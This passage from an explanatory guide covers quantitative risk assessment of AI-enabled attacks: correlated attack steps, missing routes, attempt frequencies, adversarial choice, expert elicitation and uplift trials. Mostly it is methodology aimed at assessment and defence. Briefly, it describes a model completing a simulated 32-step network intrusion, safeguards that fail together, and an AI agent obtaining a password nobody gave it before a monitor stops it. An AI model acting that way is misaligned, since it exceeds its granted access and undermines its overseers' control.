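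Small errors multiply too. Suppose a step succeeds half the time and an analyst splits it into five equal parts. Each part should then have a probability of about 87%. If an expert estimates 80% for each instead, the individual errors are hard to notice, but the total falls from 50% to 33%.

The method also takes a lot of work. The ransomware model has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert must give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. The researchers reduced this work somewhat by not asking about AI's effect on steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without it.

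Their rules for when to stop splitting steps are sensible. An analyst should split a step if an expert cannot judge it as a whole, or if AI helps with some parts of it and not others. They separated the ransom negotiation from the encryption for the second reason, since a language model might help a gang negotiate but would add little to the encryption. An analyst should leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but none on how it succeeds, or if the attacker's methods are largely unknown, as they are for the most capable states. Step 7 covers whether splitting makes estimates more accurate.

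### When steps share a cause

Suppose that an attack has six steps and that each succeeds half the time. If they are independent, the chain succeeds with probability

0.5⁶ = 1.6%

Now suppose that a hidden condition is true half the time. It might be that nobody at the target company watches the security alerts. When the condition is true, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and when it is false, 10%. Averaged over both cases, each step still succeeds half the time, so an analyst who looked at the steps one by one would notice nothing. But the chain now succeeds with probability

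0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%

The independent calculation was too low by a factor of 17, although every number in it was correct.

Correct conditional probabilities would have prevented the error. An attacker who has passed the first step is probably facing a company where nobody is watching, so the chance of passing the second step is 82%, and the chance of passing each later step is about 90%. Multiplying these by the initial 50% gives 26.6% again. If the experts consider only the immediately preceding step, they will say 82% for every step after the first, and the result will be about 19%, which is much closer than 1.6% but still too low.

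How much the yearly total varies also depends on whether the hidden condition differs between attempts or is the same for all of them. With 100 attempts a year, the average is about 27 successes either way. If the condition differs from company to company, most years will be close to that average. If it is the same for everyone, such as whether a new AI model is good enough to guide the attack, a year will have either about 53 successes or none.

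Shared causes have the opposite effect at an OR node, where they usually lower the combined probability. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two errors that each occur 5% of the time. If they are independent, both occur 0.25% of the time and at least one occurs 9.75% of the time. With the correlation in the example, the chance of both rises to 1.67% and the chance of at least one falls to 8.33%. An analyst who ignores a shared cause will therefore usually underestimate the probability of completing a chain of necessary steps and overestimate the probability that at least one of several alternative routes succeeds.

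Attempts can also depend on one another. Touzet and colleagues note that attackers learn, so the failure of their first 100 phishing messages shapes the 101st. A model that treats the messages as independent, each with the same odds of success, will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

### AI capability as a common cause

AI is likely to create this kind of dependence because an attacker can use the same model at every step. A model that turns out better than expected at finding software flaws will probably also be better at writing the code to exploit them and at searching the stolen files.

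Benchmark scores support the same conclusion. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 configurations of leading models (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both papers used scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs a public leaderboard, so they are not independent confirmations.

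A single score does not fully describe a model's abilities. Zhu could predict a model's result on a left-out benchmark slightly better from three factors than from one, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a single capability scale, cites an analysis that found a second pattern, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. The benchmarks in Zhu's study cover subjects like academic knowledge and professional work, and a break-in may call for a different mix of skills. It seems safest to assume strong but incomplete dependence among the steps that AI can help with, and weaker dependence among the physical steps.

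A small improvement at every step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long chain. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A later version of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, that would require a 98.4% success rate at each one. A model with a 95% success rate at each step would complete the attack only 19% of the time. Someone judging each step separately might consider the difference between 95% and 98.4% too small to record.

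Safeguard failures can also be correlated, which matters because harm requires all of the safeguards to fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions threaten several techniques at once. One such condition is a sudden jump in AI capability, which could both help an attacker through the steps and disable the safeguards. Their analysis is theoretical, so it identifies where correlation is likely but doesn't measure it.

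The most direct remedy is to give the shared cause its own node. The analyst calculates the chain once with the condition true and once with it false, then averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each case, as in the 26.6% example. Murray and colleagues similarly make the estimates for the steps depend on the AI model's benchmark scores. They also take all the inputs for each simulation run from one expert, so that no run combines an optimist's figure for one step with a pessimist's for the next. If nobody can name the shared cause, a statistical function called a copula can link the steps while leaving each one's own probability unchanged. Murray and colleagues left copulas out for simplicity.

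They also left out a link between susceptibility and the number of attackers, though they expect more people to try an attack if it becomes easier. Suppose that in half of all years there are 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success, and in the other half 300 attempts with a 3% chance. Multiplying the averages gives 200 × 2% = 4 successes a year, but the true average is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists such interdependencies as part of a central challenge for the field.

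Dependence causes less error when analysts add up separate scenarios. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that expected losses add up correctly whether or not the scenarios are independent, but dependence changes the chance of several severe losses at once. The paper also distinguishes common causes from propagation, in which one failure causes the next. This distinction matters when choosing a defence. Isolating the power grid from the banks may stop a failure from spreading between them, but it will not help if both run on the same faulty AI model.

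### Routes missing from the tree

Suppose that an analyst finds three independent routes to the loss event, each with a 5% chance of success, and that the attacker can try them all. The OR formula gives

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

If there is a fourth route that the analyst missed, also at 5%, the true figure is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

Schneier's advice was to hand the tree to somebody else, let them add what they can think of, and repeat this for months if necessary. He admitted that an attack could still be missing at the end. Bayesian networks can allow for this with a "leak" term, the probability that the event comes about by some route not in the model. If ℓ is the leak, the OR formula becomes

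P = 1 − (1 − ℓ) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Murray and colleagues set this term to zero to keep a first attempt simple, though they acknowledge that it is important and do not claim to have found every route. This may introduce little error for common crimes, because the main routes are well known. It is harder to defend for catastrophes, where the listed routes may all have very low probabilities. If the three known routes each have a 0.1% chance of success and the missing one has a 5% chance, the total is 5.3%, nearly all of it from the missing route.

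If there are past cases, the analyst can estimate the leak from the share of successful attacks that used a route not already in the tree. If one in ten did, the 14.3% becomes 14.3% ÷ 0.9, or about 16%. If there are no past cases, the analyst has to estimate the leak by judgement, and leaving it at zero is almost certainly wrong.

A narrow scenario is acceptable if it is labeled as narrowly as it is modeled. The ransomware model covers only gangs that enter through a flaw in internet-facing software, and its developers used a figure of about 29% for the share of break-ins that start by exploiting a flaw. Presenting the result as the risk from ransomware in general would be a mistake.

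### What a reviewer should look for

A reviewer can usually see signs of these errors in the diagram and in the reasons experts gave for their numbers, without redoing the model.

| Sign | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The same reason, such as "a capable model", appears under several steps | Hidden common cause | Recalculate with that reason true, then false, and weight the results |
| Later steps have the same probabilities they would have in isolation | Experts ignored the earlier successes | Ask again, beginning "given that the attacker has got this far" |
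| A long chain of middling probabilities gives a tiny total | Treating dependent steps as independent, or including unnecessary ones | Compare the total with the success rate of similar attacks |
| Several safeguards rely on the same model or training method | Safeguards that fail together | Ask what single change would defeat them all |
| Real incidents do not fit any path in the tree | Missing route | Add the route, and use the share of such incidents to set the leak |
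| Blocking one step brings the risk almost to zero | Missing way around that step | Ask a specialist how an attacker would respond to the block |
| The leak is zero and nobody has given a reason | Assuming that the list is complete | Recalculate with several values and report the range |

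## Step 3: Estimate how often the harm is attempted

The pathway shows how one attempt could lead to the loss event. To get a yearly figure, the analyst also needs the number of attempts per year, which usually has less evidence behind it than any other term in the model. There are partial counts for common crimes, but often no recorded attempts to cause a catastrophe.

### Actors and attempts per actor

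Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts in two:

attempts per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year

Estimating the number of actors separately from how often each one attacks is useful because AI can change one without the other. A model that writes working malware may bring in people who could not attack before, while a model that automates routine work lets an existing gang take on more victims. Defensive measures also affect the two factors differently. For example, arrests reduce the number of actors, and seizing a gang's servers reduces how often it can attack.

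There is little direct evidence on either factor. Gangs do not publish their staff lists, costs or numbers of campaigns, and what they do reveal mostly concerns successful attacks. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and some keep quiet to protect their reputations. An analyst can start estimating the number of actors from the groups that police and security companies have named. Analysts usually estimate attempts per actor by starting with the number of known victims per group and scaling it up for unreported and failed attacks. In an invented example, 50 gangs have 1,000 known victims a year between them, one victim in five reports the attack, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. That gives 1,000 × 5 × 20 = 100,000 attempts a year, or 2,000 per gang. An error in either correction produces a proportional error in the total.

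Murray and colleagues found widely different values for the same statistic in different sources. Many of their figures were also two or three years old, which helped in one way, because few attackers used AI then and the figures could serve as a baseline without it. Newer crime statistics already include whatever AI has contributed, so analysts can't use them as that baseline.

Expert judgement is also weaker here than elsewhere in the risk model. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on ransomware, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues also had language models simulate experts. The language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%.

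The analyst also has to decide what counts as one attempt. Suppose that 50 gangs each send a phishing message to 1,000 people four times a year, and that one message in 10,000 leads to a loss. The analyst can count 200,000 messages, each with a 0.01% chance of success, or 200 campaigns, each with a chance of about 10%. Both give about 20 losses a year. But an analyst who takes the number of messages from one report and the success rate of campaigns from another will get 20,000.

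### Fifty years without an event

Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, which presumably does not happen at present. Suppose 50 years of records contain no such attempt. An event with a 1% chance each year would be absent from 50 years of records about 60% of the time, so the obvious estimate, zero divided by 50, could be too low.

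The analyst can instead ask how high the yearly chance *p* could be before an empty record became surprising. The chance of 50 empty years in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. If the analyst sets this to 5%,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

For a long record of *n* years, *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and here it gives 3/50, or 6%. This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true chance were above 6%, a 50-year record with no events would occur less than 5% of the time. An analyst who uses it as a best estimate will probably overstate the risk.

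Bayesian methods do give a best estimate, but they need a prior, which is an assumption about *p* made before looking at the record. Two priors are common. The uniform prior treats every value of *p* as equally likely, and the average after 50 empty years is

(0 + 1) / (50 + 2) = 1.9%

The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values near 0% and 100%, and the average is

(0 + 0.5) / (50 + 1) = 1.0%

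The zero in each formula is the number of recorded events. With an empty record, the whole numerator comes from the prior.

The meaning of the 6% bound also depends on what is missing from the record. If the record contains no *successful* attacks, the 6% is a bound on loss events and already accounts for the chance that an attack succeeds. Multiplying it by a susceptibility of 10% would make the bound ten times too low. If the record contains no attempts at all, the analyst has to estimate what share of attempts would have been noticed. If half would have gone unnoticed, the bound doubles to 12%.

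### Which years count

These calculations assume that all 50 years are alike, but an amateur in 1990 had no AI system to ask for help. If only the four years since capable chatbots became public are relevant, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/4, or 0.75 attempts a year. Treating that rate as a 75% probability overstates the risk because the record is so short. The exact upper bound on the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 53%.

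| Relevant record | 95% upper bound | Average, uniform prior | Average, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 6% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 years | 53% | 17% | 10% |

The estimate depends mostly on the reference period. Shortening it from 50 years to four changes every figure by a factor of about nine or ten, while switching priors changes the average by a factor of two at most. The record contains no events whose dates might show when the rate changed, so it gives no basis for choosing a period. Someone who thinks the relevant AI arrived only this year has almost no record to use.

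An analyst can still use the older years. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes a study of earthquakes and tsunamis that followed the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The data went back to the year 840 and showed that very large earthquakes had become more frequent, which made it possible to calculate the probability of such an accident for both a constant rate and a rising one. An analyst can do the same for attacks. If the rate of attempts has doubled every ten years, 50 years without an attempt count as about 14 years at today's rate, and the upper bound is about 0.2 attempts a year. If the rate has doubled every year, they count as only two, and the bound is 1.5. Unlike the earthquake data, these years contain no events from which to estimate the trend, so the analyst has to assume one, though the assumption is at least explicit.

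Analysts can also widen the class of events they count. When nuclear power plants were new, analysts took data on some plant parts from the reactors in US Navy submarines. Similarly, an analyst of the uranium plant could look at amateur attacks on any industrial site. A wider class will include some events, but they will resemble the feared event less, and someone has to judge what share of them to count toward the estimate.

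### When the baseline is zero

Models of AI risk often multiply a baseline by an uplift. If the baseline is zero, the result is zero no matter how large the uplift is. The method therefore gives an estimate of zero for attacks that only AI makes possible.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the uranium example, the number of actors and the attempts per actor would both be zero in the baseline. Analysts would have to choose realistic absolute values for both once amateurs have AI, which the paper regards as a different problem from estimating the relative change in an existing attack. Murray and colleagues say that entirely novel attacks, which they class as unknown unknowns, would need another approach.

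Putting a small number in place of the zero doesn't help much. A baseline of 1% and a tenfold uplift give 10%, but the 1% came from the prior and the length of the record. It is better to add the new attempts as a separate term:

attempts with AI = (baseline × uplift) + new attempts

new attempts = people who want to try × share whom AI makes able × attempts each per year

Suppose 500 people would like to attack such a plant, AI makes 2% of them able to, and each of these tries once in ten years. That gives 500 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1 new attempt a year. All three numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, but evidence could change each estimate. For instance, researchers could test how far amateurs get on a simulated plant with and without AI.

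### Near misses

Near misses are another source of evidence, and people often ignore them. According to Paté-Cornell, several near misses preceded the 2010 blowout of a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew hoped that because the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not do so on their watch.

Paté-Cornell's own study of the space shuttle shows that an analyst can estimate a risk before it has caused a disaster. About 25,000 black tiles protected the orbiter from heat on re-entry. Paté-Cornell and a colleague mapped where debris had struck the orbiter over about 30 flights, where the heat was greatest, where losing one tile might lead to the loss of its neighbours, and which vital systems lay underneath. They estimated that the tiles would cause the loss of a shuttle about once in 1,000 missions, roughly a tenth of the total risk. One reviewer rejected the study because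 it was not based on "data", meaning missions lost because of the tiles, of which there had been none. In 2003 a piece of insulation from the external tank struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia, and all the astronauts on board died. The study had considered better attachment of that insulation as one possible improvement.

The arithmetic for near misses is

harm per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

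Suppose there have been six near misses in four years, or 1.5 a year. If each had a 2% chance of ending in disaster, the estimate is 3% a year. The 2% has to come from knowledge of the safeguards that remained, because the count alone doesn't improve the estimate. For six near misses without a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/6 on the chance that one becomes a disaster. Multiplying that by 1.5 near misses a year gives 0.75 disasters a year, the same bound that four years without a disaster gave, because the number of near misses cancels out. Any improvement therefore comes entirely from the kind of detail that the shuttle analysts had about heat, debris and the systems under the tiles.

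For AI, an analyst can reasonably count a threat event when somebody or something completed at least one step of the pathway in real use and the analyst can name what stopped it. A failed attack therefore counts in full. For example, an engineer might find AI-written malware in a plant's office network before it reaches the controls, or an AI agent might obtain a password that nobody gave it before a monitor cuts it off. A high benchmark score would not qualify because nobody was attempting any harm, though it is evidence about the chance of success.

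AI companies and security firms hold most of the relevant records. Murray and colleagues suggest that future work use private incident data like Google's. A count of near misses rises when monitoring improves, so an analyst needs to know how much activity people were monitoring as well as how many incidents they caught.

### Attackers who choose

Attackers can study defences and go elsewhere, so a rate suits them less well than it suits earthquakes, which do not respond to defences. This problem was the main issue in a dispute over the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security completed in 2006.

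The assessment covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree that ran from the terrorists' decision to attack to the consequences. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) explains that experts gave probabilities for the terrorists' choice of target and agent, their success in acquiring the agent, and so on, much as they would for an earthquake or a reactor failure. Simulations estimated the casualties, and the department ranked the agents by risk.

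The department had asked the National Research Council to review the work. The council's book, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), reported mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and a more basic problem with how the assessment represented terrorists. A draft, which DHS (2008) quoted in its reply, said that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

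Parnell and four other members of the review committee illustrated this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to Al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to it using planes, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an analyst who adds up the risks from all the targets and weapons can still get a large total. The more serious problem is that fixed probabilities don't account for attackers changing their plans in response to defences. Suppose that terrorists are equally likely to use either of two agents, each of which would kill 10,000 people, and that a vaccine cuts the deaths from one of them to 1,000. With fixed probabilities, the expected deaths per attack fall to 5,500, but if the terrorists switch to the other agent, the figure stays at 10,000.

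DHS replied that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. It also argued that the committee's alternative models amounted to worst-case planning, because they assumed that terrorists know which choices will cause the most harm, something even the US government could not always predict after years of modelling. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists *expect*, and nobody has those data. This is a good objection to the alternatives, but it does not show how a fixed probability could capture terrorists switching from one agent to another.

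The two sides also disagreed about units. The department had expressed each agent's risk as a share of the total because of the uncertainties, and said its users wanted this. The committee thought shares hid essential information. Shares can help officials divide a budget between agents, but not decide how large the budget should be.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticized the formula behind several American methods for protecting infrastructure. Cox argued that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms, that the risks it produces do not add up properly, that it cannot show how best to divide a defensive budget, and that its terms are subjective and ambiguous. These criticisms also apply to FAIR, because the formula's three terms correspond closely to FAIR's threat event frequency,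 susceptibility and loss magnitude.

Step 2 showed that a link between the number of attempts and their chance of success can distort a total. It can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that attackers target site A more often when its defences are down. In a quiet year it has one attempt, with a 10% chance of success. In a bad year it has nine attempts, each with a 90% chance. Half the years are bad. Site B has five attempts every year, each with a 60% chance.

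| | Average attempts | Average chance | Product of averages | True successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Site B | 5 | 60% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The product of the averages puts B first, although A suffers more successful attacks.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more favorable, calling threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking down risk. But it described risk as a *function* of the three terms, which allows them to depend on one another. An analyst can accept both views by keeping the three terms and checking for dependence before multiplying their averages.

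Brown, who had sat on the review committee, and Cox took the argument further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). If attackers can read the defender's estimates, they may respond in ways that make those estimates wrong. For example, suppose the defender ranks five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who avoids the two ranked most likely and the two ranked least likely will choose the third, whichever attack that is.

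Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers may also learn things that the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one attack or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the obvious attack, so an ordinary analysis would put the whole budget there. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work. The expected deaths then follow from their figures:

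| Defence | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can investigate B | Attacker can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Defending B alone is best only if the attacker can't investigate. The probability that the attacker picks A is 0%, 40% or 30% in the three cases, so a defender who doesn't know which case applies can't enter a single correct figure. This is relevant to AI, which Murray and colleagues note may help attackers with strategy and planning.

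### Ways to handle choice

Brown and Cox recommend working with the whole set of possible probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. In the table, that defence is splitting the budget, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000. Cox also proposes a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence. Paté-Cornell describes a game model of the insurgency on the Philippine island of Mindanao that represented the moves and motives of the government and the insurgents. Such models can show how attackers might switch targets, but they depend on knowing what attackers want and believe, which was the department's complaint.

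An attacker cost model is simpler and suits criminals who want money. It assumes that people attack when they expect to come out ahead:

expected profit = (chance of success × gain) − cost of the attempt − expected cost of getting caught

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of bringing in $50,000, costs $1,300 to mount and carries an expected penalty of $100. The attacker loses $400 on average, so nobody who works this out will try. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attacker makes $400 on average, and attempts can begin. The model can therefore help when the baseline is zero, although the analyst still has to estimate how many people would notice the opportunity and take it. It is less useful for estimating attempts by people who want to kill on a large scale or by a misaligned AI system. The sections on biological attack and loss of control discuss those rates.

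If no estimate of the frequency is defensible, the analyst can leave it out and report what would follow *if* somebody tried, as the insurers who priced the imaginary Atlanta bomb did. This scenario-conditional estimate can still guide a decision, because it shows how frequent attempts would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance of success from 20% to 5%, and a successful attack would cost $2 billion. The safeguard saves 0.15 × $2 billion = $300 million per attempt, so it is worth buying if attempts happen more than once every 30 years, or about 3.3% a year. For the uranium plant, both Bayesian averages are below 3.3% if all 50 years count, but well above it if only the last four do.

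## Step 4: Estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds

Analysts need a probability of success for each step of the pathway, and AI may have changed that probability. Incident reports give some idea of how often attackers succeeded at a step before AI could help them, but few records show how often they succeed with it. AI developers and researchers publish many test scores, but these measure how well a model solves puzzles, so someone has to judge what they imply about a criminal's chance of success against a real victim.

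Murray and colleagues call a measurement that serves this purpose a key risk indicator. Incident reports or trials with human volunteers could supply one, but the researchers chose benchmarks, which are cheap to run and work on any model. For the cyber study, they looked at 24 benchmarks and used two. They often rejected a benchmark because its questions were multiple-choice or because another AI model graded the answers.

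Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" tasks, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. Its measure of difficulty is the time the fastest human team needed, which ranges from a few minutes to about a day. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to detect, exploit or repair, taken from programmes that pay people to report flaws. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings and asked an expert to check some of them.

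### The elicitation question

Few experts could say how much a model that scores 55% would help a ransomware gang. The analyst therefore picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty and asks experts about each one: if this is the hardest task a model can solve, how likely is this actor, with full access to the model, to complete this step? Such a model succeeds at the task more than nine times in ten, solves easier ones, and usually fails at harder ones. Experts should consider what else the model could do, not only the skills the task tests.

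The answers give points on a curve. Suppose an expert says 40% for a model whose limit is a one-hour task and 60% for one whose limit is a four-hour task (invented figures). A model whose limit is a two-hour task is halfway between them in doublings of time, which gives 50%, or a third of the way in hours, which gives about 47%. The analyst can then estimate the effect of a new model from its score without consulting the experts again. The curve assumes that a model that can solve a hard task can also solve all the easier ones. Some models won't, and the analyst will have to approximate for them.

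To collect the answers, Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol, a form of expert elicitation named after its four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the evidence and answers alone.
2. Discuss: the experts compare answers and reasons. They are there to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and they don't have to agree.
3. Estimate: each expert answers again in private.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

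Each answer has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the limits. For example, an expert might give a range of 30% to 60%, a best guess of 40%, and 80% confidence in the range. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and letting them choose the limits before stating their confidence is meant to reduce this. The range describes uncertainty about the average success rate, not differences between gangs.

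### One benchmark and one step

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) examines the chance of success at a single step. A crime group has tricked its way into a large American company and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put its chance of success without AI at 25%. Experts in a two-hour online workshop estimated the chance with AI, using five Cybench tasks and spending 15 minutes on each.

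The researchers split the experts into two groups, and the groups drifted apart. These are the averages of their final answers:

| Fastest human time for the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than solving neatly packaged puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both groups had the same test results, but they disagreed about whether Cybench measures anything that matters to a criminal, so a more precise score would not have reduced their disagreement.

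The paper's overall estimates of the chance of success were 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that solved all of Cybench. These estimates come from very few people. Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers dropped two of those for misreading what was asked. That left three people in Group A and two in Group B for the harder tasks.

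The individual answers also show how the procedure can go wrong. Two members of Group A gave a lower probability for the two-hour task than for the 42-minute one, and one explained that the longer task looked more tedious than creative. But under the terms of the question, a model that can solve the two-hour task can also solve the 42-minute one, so it can't be less useful. Discussion may also have made each group look more certain than it was. On the four-hour task, one member of Group A went from 40% to 55% after hearing two colleagues say about 60%. In Group B, an expert decided during the discussion to give less weight to how hard a puzzle was and more to whether it resembled a real network. The same experts might have given different estimates in different groups.

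### Nine experts on ransomware

The December study of ransomware against small companies was more thorough. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. These experts worked on their own over a longer period. Between the two rounds, they had one online discussion, moderated by people with strong forecasting records.

The experts' wide disagreement over quantities, mentioned in Step 3, grew as the tasks became harder, while their much smaller disagreement over probabilities stayed about the same. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a step that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by a factor of 1.67 at most, whereas the number of gangs could rise tenfold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling alone may explain the difference, so we can't conclude from it that the experts understood the attack steps better.

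They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people probably should when well-informed colleagues disagree with them. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were no less confident when they were far from everyone else. One expert gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of difficulty. Each expert counts for a ninth of the result, so one such mistake can change it noticeably.

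Expert review can catch some errors. In a separate test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, then sent all twelve to a reviewer, who objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for cases without AI, where cybersecurity staff have experience to draw on.

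### Language models as substitute experts

Nine scenarios with several steps and five levels of capability require thousands of estimates, more than any panel would provide, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The human panel covered only one scenario. For the other eight, the estimates of AI's effect come only from these simulated experts. One human expert checked them for implausible values.

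On the scenario that both panels judged, the simulated experts matched the human ones much better on probabilities than on quantities. Their probabilities differed by no more than 15%, and the average gap was within 6%. Even a 6% gap can matter in a long chain. If the simulated experts were 6% too low at each of seven steps, their estimate of the chance of completing all seven would be about 35% too low.

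Close agreement doesn't show that either panel is right, because a language model is trained on much of what experts write and may repeat their mistakes. In earlier tests, the simulated experts also agreed with one of the two groups from the pilot, doubting that a model that had mastered Cybench would help attackers much. If the researchers had compared them only with the other group, the method would have looked much worse.

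The simulated experts also produced some odd results. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, and in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the total risk *fell* when attackers used the AI of 2025. Part of the reason was that they expected AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way. The rest came from the ranges. A common formula for the average of an uncertain quantity is

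average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline is a best guess of 10 attacks a year, with limits of 1 and 100, which gives an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 11 but gives limits of 5 and 20, the average falls to 11.5. AI then roughly halves the number of attacks in the model, even though the expert believes it makes them slightly more common. An analyst should therefore compare the ranges as well as the best guesses before accepting that AI has reduced a risk.

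### Measuring cost instead

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed measuring how much AI reduces the resources an attack needs. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked out seven typical attacks, the list from which SaferAI later took its routes. In each attack they looked for bottlenecks, the steps that need the most time, money or skill. (Murray and colleagues give the cut-off as 10% of the attack's total resources.) The measure would be how much a model reduces what those steps need, tracked over time.

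In an invented example, an attack takes 100 hours: 5 to study the target, 70 to find a usable flaw, 20 to write the malware and 5 to negotiate the ransom. AI that did all the negotiating would save 5 hours, while AI that cut the search for a flaw by 80% would save 56 and let the same gang mount 2.3 times as many attacks. Writing malware would then take up nearly half of the remaining time, up from a fifth, so it would be the obvious step to test next.

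Much of that effect belongs in Step 3, where Murray and colleagues account for cost, because cheaper attacks mean more attempts even if each is no more likely to succeed. For the steps of an attack, they prefer probabilities, which have one clear meaning, while a single cost figure has to convert hours, money and expertise into a common unit. The two approaches are compatible, and an analyst modeling profit-seeking criminals will probably want both.

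So far, the cost approach is more a proposal than a measurement. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. They didn't report measured savings in hours or dollars. The model succeeded most often at staying hidden (40%) and least often at exploiting software flaws (6%). The model is long out of date, but the pattern suggested that evaluators were focusing on the wrong skills. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) noted in their summary of the work, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, that existing tests often overlooked how attackers avoid detection and keep their access to a system.

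### Trials with people

An uplift trial comes closer to measuring the chance that an attempt succeeds. Researchers give the same task to people with AI and people without it, and compare how many succeed. The analyst then doesn't have to guess a criminal's chance of success from results on a puzzle. Uplift trials were the pilot's main recommendation for narrowing the gap between its two groups.

Suppose 100 volunteers work with AI and 100 without, and 40 people in the first group succeed compared with 25 in the second. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28. Narrowing it would take many more volunteers. Developers may also have released a better model by the time the results are ready. The volunteers have to resemble the attackers, too. Researchers could find people with the skills of an amateur hacker, but not a team from a major state's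 intelligence service. A trial also can't measure a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas experts can at least imagine one. Trials seem most useful for checking a few points on the experts' curve.

### Safeguards, defenders and untested skills

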